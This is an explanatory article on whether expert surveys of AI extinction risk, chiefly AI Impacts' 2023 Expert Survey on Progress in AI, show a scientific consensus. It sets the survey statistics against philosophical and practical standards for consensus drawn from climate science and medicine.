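# Whether Expert Surveys of AI Extinction Risk Show a Scientific Consensus

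## What the surveys asked and what they found

In expert surveys of extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI), AI researchers estimate how likely the technology is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. The largest surveys have had thousands of respondents, and journalists often cite the results as evidence of what scientists believe.

Press coverage does not settle whether a survey supports a claim such as "scientists agree AI could wipe us out". In January 2024, journalists reported that one such survey had found that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* reported that the same survey showed no consensus in the field on the risks.

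People who put the chance of AI wiping us out at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two would both say that it "could" happen. The surveys avoid this vagueness by asking for a number, but the numbers also need some explanation.

### Probabilities for an event that can happen only once

A researcher who answers "5%" is expressing a degree of belief, which statisticians call a subjective probability. The researcher finds human extinction about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket from a box of twenty. Repeated throws can show that a fair die lands on six about one throw in six, but researchers can't measure a rate of extinction this way, because human extinction does not repeat and there is no record of earlier civilisations with advanced AI.

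Two researchers with the same information can give very different probabilities of extinction without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they weigh the arguments differently. If a person assigns probabilities to outcomes that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, the total must be 100%, but no rule fixes how much of that belongs to extinction. The opening page of the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked respondents for their "current best guesses".

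No single outcome would show that an answer of 5% was wrong, because events with a 5% chance usually don't happen but sometimes do. About one in twenty of the events that good forecasters give a 5% chance will happen, but checking this requires their answers to many questions, not just one about extinction.

Survey reports also use percentages for shares of respondents. In "47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%", 47% is a share of people and 10% is a probability. A "5% chance" in a headline is a probability that respondents stated, not the share of researchers who expect extinction or a measurement of the danger.

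### Median, mean and percentile

Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, is 16.2%. If the highest answer were 15% instead of 65%, the mean would drop to 6.2%, but the median would still be 5%.

So a few high answers can pull the mean far above what most of the group said, while barely changing the median. The median shows only the middle answer, not how far the other answers are from it, so it should not be taken as the "true" figure. A second group, with answers of 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%, has the same median as the first, but its members nearly agree with each other.

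A median can also be correctly described in two ways. In the first group, three of five people put the risk at 5% or more, and three of five put it at 5% or less, because the middle person counts in both. A writer can use the first statement to alarm readers or the second to reassure them.

Percentiles show how far apart the answers lie. A percentile is the answer below which a given percentage of the responses fall. In the first group, four of the five people, or 80%, gave an answer below 65%, so 65% is the 80th percentile. Percentiles are coarse in a group this small because each person makes up 20% of it. With a thousand answers, the 5th and 95th percentiles are useful because 90% of the answers lie between them.

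### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Many of the figures people cite come from a single series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, under its lead researcher Katja Grace. Each round goes to people who recently published at leading AI venues, and most questions stay the same so that answers can be compared over time.

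The 2024 results had not appeared by early December 2026, although Grace described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, dated 31 October 2025. The 2023 round is therefore the latest in the series with published results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report on that round by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, so a citation dated 2025 refers to answers from October 2023.

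For that round the team collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Most machine learning research appears at conferences. The list had about 21,800 names and 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In the much smaller 2022 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML only and received 738 responses.

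In 2023, 2,778 researchers answered at least one question, which is 15% of those with a working address. They may differ from the other 85%, and the team tried to limit this problem in two ways. It first ran a trial that offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. The team also kept the invitation vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so that people with strong views on the danger would have less reason to opt in or stay away.

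Nearly everyone received a general question about the long-run effects of very advanced AI. The survey then randomly assigned each person one of three questions about extinction. About half got the main version and about a quarter got each of the other two, so the main question has 1,321 answers even though the survey had 2,778 respondents.

The three versions of the extinction question together have 2,637 answers, or 95% of all respondents. On average, 96% of the people who saw one of the survey's ordinary questions answered it. The gap therefore does not mean that half the researchers saw the extinction question and declined to answer, though AI Impacts reports that this misunderstanding has spread.

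Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, so if they give clearly different answers to differently worded questions, the wording is the likely cause. It also introduces some chance error, because the people who happened to get a question may be slightly more or less worried than the rest. For a share near one half, that error is at most about three percentage points either way with 1,321 answers, and about four with 655.

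### What researchers answered in 2023

The main question was, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction ..." It set no time limit, and it covered both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over their fate. How respondents divided their probability between the two is unknown, and AI Impacts warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading shorthand for the result.

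AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The answers of the five imaginary researchers above have the same median and mean. In both cases, a minority with high answers raises the mean above the median.

| Question in the 2023 round | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances (main question) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
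| The same outcome through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same outcome from future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last row comes from the general question. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

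Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome on the scale of extinction. One passage in the report by Grace and colleagues uses "greater than 10%" for three of these shares, where the abstract uses "at least". The abstract must be right, because if 51% of respondents had answered the second question with more than 10%, the median answer would be above 10%, and it is not.

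The general question also covered good outcomes. On average, respondents gave a 23% probability to extremely good outcomes and 9% to extremely bad ones, and 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Yet 48% of these optimists still put at least a 5% probability on an extremely bad outcome. Many respondents were therefore both optimistic about AI and seriously worried about catastrophe, so quoting only the 68% or only the 5% leaves out part of their views.

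The answers varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the main question and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. Kauk compared these with the answers 241 language models gave to the same question, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. A reader who checks the claim by asking a chatbot will therefore probably get a figure near 10% and an impression of agreement that the human answers do not support. The models' estimates are also not independent evidence, since they plausibly echo published surveys and other human writing.

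The median can also stay the same while the answers change. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. At the low end, 25% of the 2022 respondents put the chance at exactly 0%, according to AI Impacts.

All of the 2023 answers predate current AI systems. About half of the models that Kauk queried in November 2026 came out in March 2026 or later, more than two years after the researchers had filled in the questionnaire. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that put an adapted version of the main question to the audience of an event at Harvard University, lists the advance in AI capabilities since 2023 among the possible reasons why its audience gave far higher answers, with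 a median of around 50%. (The audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, so the comparison says little about AI researchers.)

Researchers would not necessarily give higher risk estimates today, even if they expect powerful AI sooner. ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes fell. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the change in the sample probably does not explain the drop. Until newer answers to the same questions appear, any claim about how opinion has moved since 2023 is a guess, and the 2023 figures should be cited with their date.

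### Three ways to read the same answers

These figures can be read as showing a majority view, meaning a claim that more than half of a group accepts, even if many others reject it. On the general question, most respondents (58%) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If the threshold is raised to 10%, there is no longer a majority on three of the four questions.

On another reading, the main result is the spread of the estimates, from researchers who answered 0% to those who answered 70%, and the median is merely a point in between. The Decoder's report of a fragmented field is closer to this reading.

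The statement "scientists agree AI could wipe us out" is justified only if someone has stated the claim and shown that nearly everyone in the relevant group accepts it. Reporters can easily present a majority view as agreement. Pillay (2024), writing in TIME about the 2023 survey, wrote that the researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise AI safety research. In fact, 70% of respondents wanted society to give such research more priority than it had, 22% wanted about the same, and 8% wanted less.

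## What makes agreement a scientific consensus

A scientific consensus is very broad agreement on a stated claim among the relevant scientists, reached because of the evidence. The reason for the agreement matters as much as its extent, because people also agree out of loyalty or self-interest, or because they share a mistake. Philosophers of science have worked out how an outsider might tell these cases apart. Researchers in climate science and medicine have had to decide how much agreement is enough.

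### Why the scientists agree

The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that someone who can't check a claim may infer that it is true from scientists' agreement only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. Similarly, squeaks in the kitchen, chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard are good grounds for believing in a mouse because nothing else explains them as well. Agreement among scientists usually has several possible explanations, and the outsider has to rule out the ones that have nothing to do with knowledge.

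Scientists who agree may be right only by luck, or a shared prejudice may mislead them. They may also deliberately hide their disagreements. In 1956, leading geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements among them about safe doses. They worried that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

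To exclude such explanations, Miller sets three conditions, which an agreement can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is that the scientists share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing to the same thing and not just to the same words. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, by contrast, the parties agreed on a document full of terms, such as "reproductive rights" and "family planning", that each could interpret differently. Scientists can meet this condition and still differ on deeper matters of interpretation. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means, but they all use the same mathematics, and their consensus covers what follows from it.

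The agreement must also rest on varied lines of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. Otherwise, a single faulty method could have produced the agreement. For example, if several types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is probably a feature of the sample and not an error caused by one instrument.

The last condition is social diversity, which guards against agreement that comes from a common interest or background. Miller imagines that many different kinds of studies find passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies then turn out to have paid for all of them. The evidence still seems to converge, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

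Agreement that fails these conditions is not a scientific consensus, however many scientists share it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium that causes them and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work on the bacterium. The old view had persisted for several unrelated reasons, including an influential 1954 paper, a belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies' profits from antacids.

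Surveys have a particular weakness on this account because they can record what Steve Fuller calls "accidental" agreement, in which each person comes to the same belief alone and for private reasons. Fuller's standard example is an opinion poll, because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question in the same way, and a different wording can change the result. Miller, who discusses Fuller's distinction, accepts that accidental agreement is not knowledge, and treats a consensus as a position that a community jointly accepts as a basis for research and teaching, rather than a sum of private beliefs.

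If a scientific community has accepted a claim, nearly all its members should endorse it when asked clearly. Low agreement in a well-worded survey is therefore good evidence that there is no consensus. High agreement is weaker evidence that there is one, because the reasons behind it still need checking.

### How large the share must be

Hardly anyone thinks a consensus requires complete agreement. Miller says there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few scientists deny it, because the field treats the claim as established. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) quotes the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which requires general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group and states that "consensus need not imply unanimity".

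The philosopher Peter Vickers argues in *What is future-proof science?* (2022) that a scientific claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. In an essay, *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers adds that the scientists must be willing to state the claim "unambiguously and without caveats or hedging".

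Vickers defends this threshold on historical grounds, finding no claim in the history of science that met these criteria and was later overturned. In several cases, scientists reached a solid consensus before they built the instruments that confirmed it. They agreed that continents drift before they could observe the movement as it happened, and that DNA is a double helix before microscopes could show it.

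This record is hard to check because there are few polls of past scientists. According to Miller, the acid theory of ulcers was a consensus for decades. Vickers would have to reply that fewer than 95% of the relevant scientists would have called it a fact, or that the community was not diverse enough. Without polls, a defender of the threshold can say this about any overturned theory. Passing the threshold is a strong reason to trust a claim, but falling short does not show that the claim is false.

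A little dissent can make an agreement more credible. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Finnur Dellsén argues that when most experts accept a theory and the others just follow them, the result will tend to be unanimous. If the others weigh the evidence separately, a few will probably dissent even from a true theory, because experts make mistakes. Unanimity is therefore a sign of groupthink, though often a weak one, and experts who follow the majority add no evidence for the theory.

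Dellsén illustrates this with a layperson who already knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. If the other 49 judge independently, each has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The layperson also assumes a 1% chance that the experts engaged in groupthink.

If the theory is true and the experts are independent, the chance that exactly 95 of the 100 accept it is about 18%, but the chance that all 100 do is only about 0.6%. If groupthink leads to unanimity half the time, a 1% chance of groupthink adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance that all 100 agree, which is nearly as much as the 0.6% from independent experts and a true theory. A layperson who sees all 100 agree can hardly tell whether the experts independently accepted a true theory or groupthink made them unanimous.

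Dellsén measures support by comparing how probable the observed agreement is if the theory is true with how probable it is if the theory is false. With Dellsén's figures, support is strongest when 95 of 100 experts accept the theory, and acceptance by all 100 gives only about as much support as acceptance by 86. More generally, if independent experts almost never agree on a false theory, near-unanimity is better evidence than unanimity whenever near-unanimous verdicts are more likely, relative to unanimous ones, among independent experts judging a true theory than among experts engaged in groupthink.

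Dellsén's argument doesn't cover questions that scientists are now very unlikely to be wrong about, such as the shape of the Earth, and it treats each expert as accepting or rejecting a theory, not as giving it a probability. It also applies only when a few experts dissent from an overwhelming majority. The answers to AI Impacts' extinction questions vary far too much for that, so the argument doesn't show that their spread is a strength.

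*Should We Aim for Consensus?* goes further and argues that demanding near-unanimity does harm. On this view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and deliberation improves when it includes a minority that the others can't dismiss. Scientists who expect the public to ignore them unless 95% of them agree have a reason to hide their disagreements, much as the geneticists did in 1956. It is safer for outsiders to apply the threshold afterwards as a test than for scientists to aim for it.

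### Judging agreement from outside

Most people can't assess climate models or machine learning papers, so they have to judge whom to believe. Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can do this well, and she gives criteria for doing so.

Some of the criteria concern individual experts. Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople to scientists in other fields, to researchers who publish regularly in the field, to its leaders. The weight of people's testimony rises especially steeply once they are active in research on the subject. Conflicts of interest and selective use of data are reasons to doubt a person's honesty. Avoiding peer review and repeating refuted claims are reasons to doubt their sense of responsibility. For example, a layperson can notice without knowing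 any palaeontology that a critic of evolution has responded to a series of whale fossils by just repeating that no transitional fossils exist.

Anderson accepts three kinds of evidence that a consensus exists: reviews of the published literature, surveys of trustworthy experts, and statements by a field's leading bodies. A survey is weaker evidence if its questions favoured a particular answer, if some respondents were not trustworthy experts, or if the sample was unrepresentative, and even a survey with thousands of respondents can have all three problems.

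Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the vast majority of a diverse group of researchers has come to agree, and then to accept the consensus even if a handful dissent. People who suspend judgment about a danger still have a reason to be cautious, because they haven't ruled it out.

### Counting papers

The best-known attempts to measure a scientific consensus come from climate science, and many do so by counting papers. In a 2004 study that Anderson cites, the historian Naomi Oreskes examined the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change published between 1993 and 2003. Of these, 75% endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position on it, and none rejected it.

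Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated a much larger set of 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Of these, 66.4% expressed no position on whether humans were causing global warming, 32.6% endorsed the claim, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% figure is the share of abstracts that endorsed the claim after excluding those with no position, so it describes about 4,000 of the nearly 12,000 abstracts.

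It makes sense to leave out the abstracts that stated no position, because authors rarely use an abstract to restate what their field takes for granted. Few astronomy papers, for example, mention that the Earth goes round the Sun. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers. By those ratings, only 35.5% of papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the claim. Many of the abstracts that stated no position therefore probably belonged to papers that did take one.

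The percentage of endorsements still depends heavily on the rules for counting. Oreskes treated papers on the effects of warming, or on ways to limit it, as implicit endorsements. When Cook's team applied its own stricter rules to nearly the same papers, 28% endorsed the claim and 72% took no position. Neither count found any papers that rejected it.

It is also easy to mistake a share of papers for a share of people. Dellsén correctly reports the 97.1% as a share of abstracts but then writes as though it were a share of climate scientists. The mistake does little harm here, because a survey of Earth scientists has found similarly high agreement. It would do much more harm in AI, where researchers have no reason to mention extinction in most technical papers. Excluding the papers that don't mention it would leave only researchers who chose to write about the subject, and counting those papers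 as agreement would be absurd.

### Polling scientists

A poll can measure agreement with an exact statement, even if that statement appears nowhere in the literature. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tested this approach on a claim that hardly any scientist doubts. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked whether they agreed that science had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Most invitations came from a colleague at the scientist's own institution, and answering took about ten seconds. The survey received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%.

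Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed with a claim that is as secure as almost anything in recent medicine. This is below the 95% threshold that Vickers had proposed two years earlier. Physicists agreed at almost the same rate (93.5%), so lack of expertise does not explain the shortfall. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, some enjoy being contrary, some choose "neutral" to avoid answering, and some don't pay attention.

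Wording affected the results even more. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. The team surveyed CONICET again, using a Spanish statement that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19 and leaving out the phrase about reasonable doubt. This time, 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The two groups were not identical, but it's hard to believe that a fifth of Argentina's scientists changed their minds about the virus in six months.

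People who answered later were also less likely to agree. Agreement fell from 95.2% halfway through the survey to 93.2% by the end, which means that about 89% of the later respondents agreed. If people who need a reminder disagree more often, those who never reply may disagree more often still, though the poll didn't measure their views.

Vickers and colleagues conclude that a fixed cut-off is the wrong way to read such a result. Even the percentage depends on choices such as whether to drop neutral answers or give "strongly agree" extra weight. They would instead use the result for an undisputed claim as a baseline for other claims polled in the same way. By this standard, a result of 93% in a similar poll about climate change would show a solid consensus. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the project's successor between 2024 and 2027, according to C-SCOPE's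 *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation*. This should make such comparisons easier.

### Panels that vote in rounds

In medicine, "consensus" often means that agreement within a selected panel has passed a preset threshold. A common threshold is 75%. Many panels use the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously, see the group's results, and vote again until opinions settle. The *Italian Society of Anesthesia, Analgesia, Resuscitation, and Intensive Care expert consensus statement* (2021), on lung ultrasound for COVID-19 patients, had 18 voting experts score each statement from 1 to 9. A statement passed if at least 14 of them gave it 7 or more and the median score was also at least 7.

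The level of agreement required for consensus is a convention, and it varies. A panel of Argentine medical societies used 60% in *Multidisciplinary approach to COVID-19 and cancer* (2020), while Italian surgeons and other specialists required 80% in *Prevention and Treatment of Surgical Site Infections in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026).

These panels also serve a different purpose from the polls and paper counts. *An Australian and New Zealand clinical practice guideline for the physiotherapy management of people with spinal cord injuries* (2025) uses consensus statements only where randomised trials are missing or inconclusive. Physiotherapists have to treat patients anyway, and a panel's considered opinion is better than nothing. Such a consensus fills a gap in the evidence, whereas Miller and Vickers are looking for agreement that exists because the evidence is strong. Using the 75% threshold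 to declare a scientific consensus on AI risk would confuse the two kinds of agreement.

Failing to reach the threshold also has a narrow meaning. *Treatment of pediatric flatfoot* (2026) reports on another panel with a 75% rule and warns that "no consensus" on a procedure does not mean doctors should avoid it.

### Evidence, agreement and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes between evidence, agreement and confidence, which reports on AI surveys often conflate. Under the panel's 2010 guidance, its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement separately, as low, medium or high. Together, the two ratings determine the confidence they express in the finding, from very low to very high.

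The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates likelihood separately from confidence, when its authors can give a probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Scientists can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely. They can also agree on a probability short of certainty. Anderson notes that in its 2007 report the panel put the chance that human activity had caused most of the recent warming at 90% or more.

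The median answer of 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey is an estimate of likelihood, and the wide spread of answers shows that agreement on it is low. Neither the median nor the spread measures how good the evidence is. A group could agree closely on 5% because everyone had guessed in the same way, or disagree about what good evidence implies.

Looking for agreement can also hide the outcomes that matter most. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues made this objection to the IPCC in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). The panel's report that year projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but the range left out rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to model. A reader who saw only the range could mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the panel to give extreme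 possibilities and expert disagreements as much attention as the points of agreement.

Their objection is stronger for human extinction, which is an extreme possibility by definition. A statement that every AI researcher could sign would probably leave out the estimates of the most worried, and perhaps those of the least worried too. Surveys that publish the full spread of answers avoid this, but they lack the single agreed message that makes a consensus statement easy to quote.

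### A checklist for claims of consensus

Before writing that scientists agree on something about AI risk, a writer can check five points.

1. Is there a stated claim? It has to be exact enough for a scientist to accept or reject it, and "AI is dangerous" is not.
2. Is there a defined community? The definition should settle who counts as a relevant expert before anyone looks at the answers.
3. Does a high share of that community accept the claim? About 93% is what an undisputed claim received in a large email poll, while 58% is a majority view. The share should come with an account of those who took no position.
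4. Do they accept it because of shared evidence? They should be able to point to the same findings, preferably of several kinds, and judge them by similar standards.
5. Are their judgments independent enough? A thousand people who all rely on one authority add little to what that authority believes, and a common funder or a shared interest raises a similar doubt.

A claim that meets the criteria for wording, community and share but fails the one for evidence or independence is a widespread opinion among experts rather than a scientific consensus. It may still be worth reporting as expert opinion.

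## Turning a set of probabilities into a claim people can agree on

Respondents answer the extinction questions in ESPAI by giving a probability, not by agreeing or disagreeing with a claim. To measure how much they agree with each other, someone must first state a claim that each answer either supports or contradicts.

A threshold claim is a claim that the risk is at least, or at most, a stated size, such as "the risk is at least 5%". A researcher who answered 20% agrees with that claim, and one who answered 1% disagrees. If the threshold is lowered to 1%, both agree, although neither has changed their mind. Nobody can count how many researchers support a threshold claim until the threshold is fixed.

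### Two groups with the same median

Suppose two groups of ten researchers estimate the risk. The estimates in group A are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 percent. Those in group B are 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 20, 50, 80 and 90 percent.

Both groups have a median of 5%, but the mean is 5% in group A and 25.1% in group B. Nobody in group A answers 10% or more, while 40% of group B do.

Everyone in group A accepts that the risk is at least 4% and at most 6%. A reporter could write that the group puts the risk at about 5%, and all ten members would recognise their own view. All ten also think the risk is below 10%, so a share of zero for "at least 10%" means that they completely agree on the opposite claim.

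The members of group B agree only that the risk is between 0% and 90%. Three rule out the catastrophe, and three others think it is at least 50% likely. The statement "these experts see a 5% chance" is accurate for only two of the ten. The mean is an even worse description, since nobody gave an answer within five percentage points of it.

### The strongest claim that nine in ten accept

Let S(t) be the share of respondents whose answer is at least t. In group B, S(1%) is 70%, S(5%) is 60% and S(10%) is 40%. S(0%) is 100% in any group, because nobody can answer less than zero. S(t) never rises as t increases, because anyone who thinks the risk is at least 10% also thinks it is at least 5%.

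If a claim needs the support of 90% of the group, the strongest "at least" claim uses the highest t for which S(t) is still 90% or more, because a higher threshold rules out more. This threshold is the 10th percentile, the lowest answer left after removing the lowest tenth. Any higher threshold would also lose the person who gave that answer, and support would drop below 90%.

In a group of ten, nine people must agree that the risk is at least a given number, so the highest number that works is the second-lowest answer. This is 4% in group A and 0% in group B. Every risk is at least 0%, so there is no lower limit above 0% that nine-tenths of group B would accept.

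For "at most" claims, a lower threshold is stronger, and the people to set aside are the tenth with the highest answers. The strongest "at most" claim that 90% accept is therefore the 90th percentile answer, which is 6% in group A and 80% in group B. (With only ten people, each of these percentiles falls in a gap between two answers, and the rule picks the one that keeps nine people on board. With a thousand answers, the gap hardly matters.)

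The same method works for any required share of respondents. A 95% standard uses the 5th percentile as a lower limit or the 95th as an upper limit, and a 75% standard uses the 25th or the 75th. A claim with both limits can exclude respondents whose estimates are too low as well as those whose estimates are too high, so only 80% of respondents are certain to accept that the risk lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

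S(t) is an approximation because it uses people's estimates to infer what they would agree to. ESPAI respondents were asked for their best guesses, and someone who guesses 5% might refuse to sign a statement that the risk is definitely at least 4%. AI Impacts also suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% were rounded from tiny fractions of a percent, so some people who answered 0% might accept that the risk is at least one in a million.

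### The 2023 answers under this rule

In Kauk's reanalysis of the main extinction question from 2023, the 5th percentile answer was 0% and the 95th was 70%. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The bottom of this range can't be below 0% or above the median of 5%, so the top must be between 19% and 24%. Most people answer in round numbers, so the middle half almost certainly ran from 1% to 20%.

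| Share that must accept the claim | Strongest "at least" claim | Strongest "at most" claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 75% | About 1% | About 20% |
| 90% | Between 0% and 1% | Between 20% and 70% |
| 95% | 0% | 70% |

At the 95% standard that Vickers proposed for scientific facts, researchers agree only that the risk is no more than 70%. At 90%, they may also accept a lower limit, but it is 1% at most. The 75% standard that many medical panels use gives a range with some content, from about 1% to about 20%, though the top of it is twenty times the bottom. (Because people can drop out at each end, as few as half of the respondents may accept the whole range.)

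The lower limit is even weaker in other versions of the question. When the survey asked about the next 100 years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, most likely from 0.1% to 20%. If so, a quarter of those respondents put the risk at 0.1% or less. On the general question about long-run effects in 2022, AI Impacts reports that a quarter of respondents answered 0% for extremely bad outcomes, so the strongest "at least" claim that 90% could accept was "at least 0%", which rules nothing out.

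Answers to the general question support a much lower upper limit than answers to the main question. In 2023, about nine in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 25% chance. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

AI researchers agree more closely about some predictions than about extinction, so the wide spread of their answers on extinction isn't just a result of asking them about the future. In the same survey, 82% thought it likely or very likely (a chance above 60%, in the survey's terms) that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals.

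### Why half of researchers always say at least the median

Scientific American wrote of the survey that "half of respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more." This is correct, but a sentence of the same form is true of any survey, because at least half of any set of answers are at or above the median. If every researcher had put the risk at one in a billion, it would still be true that half of them predicted a probability of one in a billion or more.

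The sentence gives the middle answer but not how many people answered close to it, and it fits group A and group B equally well.

Another ESPAI question shows that the median answer can be a minority view. In 2023, 299 respondents judged an argument that AI systems doing research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was that the argument had "about an even chance" of being broadly correct. According to AI Impacts, only 24% chose that option, while 24% chose "unlikely", 23% "quite unlikely", 20% "likely" and 9% "quite likely".

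On the general question, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more. The median answer was 5%, so at least half of respondents had to answer 5% or more, and the share is above half because many people answered exactly 5%. The 58% figure is therefore only slightly more informative than "half".

The percentile rule has the same weakness if a writer quotes only the share. "Nine in ten researchers put the risk at or above the 10th percentile" is also true of every survey. Choosing a threshold after seeing the answers guarantees the share, so the only thing worth examining is what the claim rules out. The share becomes informative if someone fixes the threshold beforehand, for example because a law or a safety standard uses it.

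AI Impacts emphasises that the median was at least 5% on all four of the 2023 questions and in every earlier round with published results. This is good evidence that the median is stable, but it doesn't show that researchers agree with each other, because group B could give the same ten answers every year and its median would never change.

### Personal uncertainty and disagreement

If ten people all put a risk at 50%, they agree perfectly, even though each is as unsure as possible about what will happen. If five answer 0% and five answer 100%, they are all certain and disagree as much as possible. The mean is 50% in both cases.

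A little arithmetic separates personal uncertainty from disagreement. Suppose an outsider picks one respondent at random and adopts that person's probability, p. The outsider's total uncertainty, measured as a variance, is m(1 − m), where m is the group's mean answer. This total is the sum of two parts:

- the average of p(1 − p) over all respondents, which reflects their personal uncertainty
- the variance of their answers, which reflects disagreement between them.

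Disagreement makes up less than 0.1% of the total in group A and 59% in group B. On the main ESPAI question, where the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation 23 points, it makes up about 39%, which is considerable but less than the share from researchers' own uncertainty. The calculation barely registers disagreement among low answers, because it treats 0.1% and 1% as nearly the same.

Answers to the general question show personal uncertainty more directly. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

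Grace and colleagues describe how "wide-open" the future looks as one of the biggest areas of consensus in the survey. This is hard to accept in the strict sense of "consensus", because by their own figures 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes and the other 36% ruled out at least one.

A single percentage also doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. One researcher may answer 5% after years of thought, and another after ten seconds. Some surveys collect more than one figure. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers for the probability that AI systems have conscious experiences, and then how confident they were in their forecasts. The median confidence was 51 on a scale where 50 meant "somewhat confident". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in up to three rounds and asked them to spread their probability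 over different levels of harm in the next five years. With answers like these, an analyst can tell whether two experts disagree or are both unsure.

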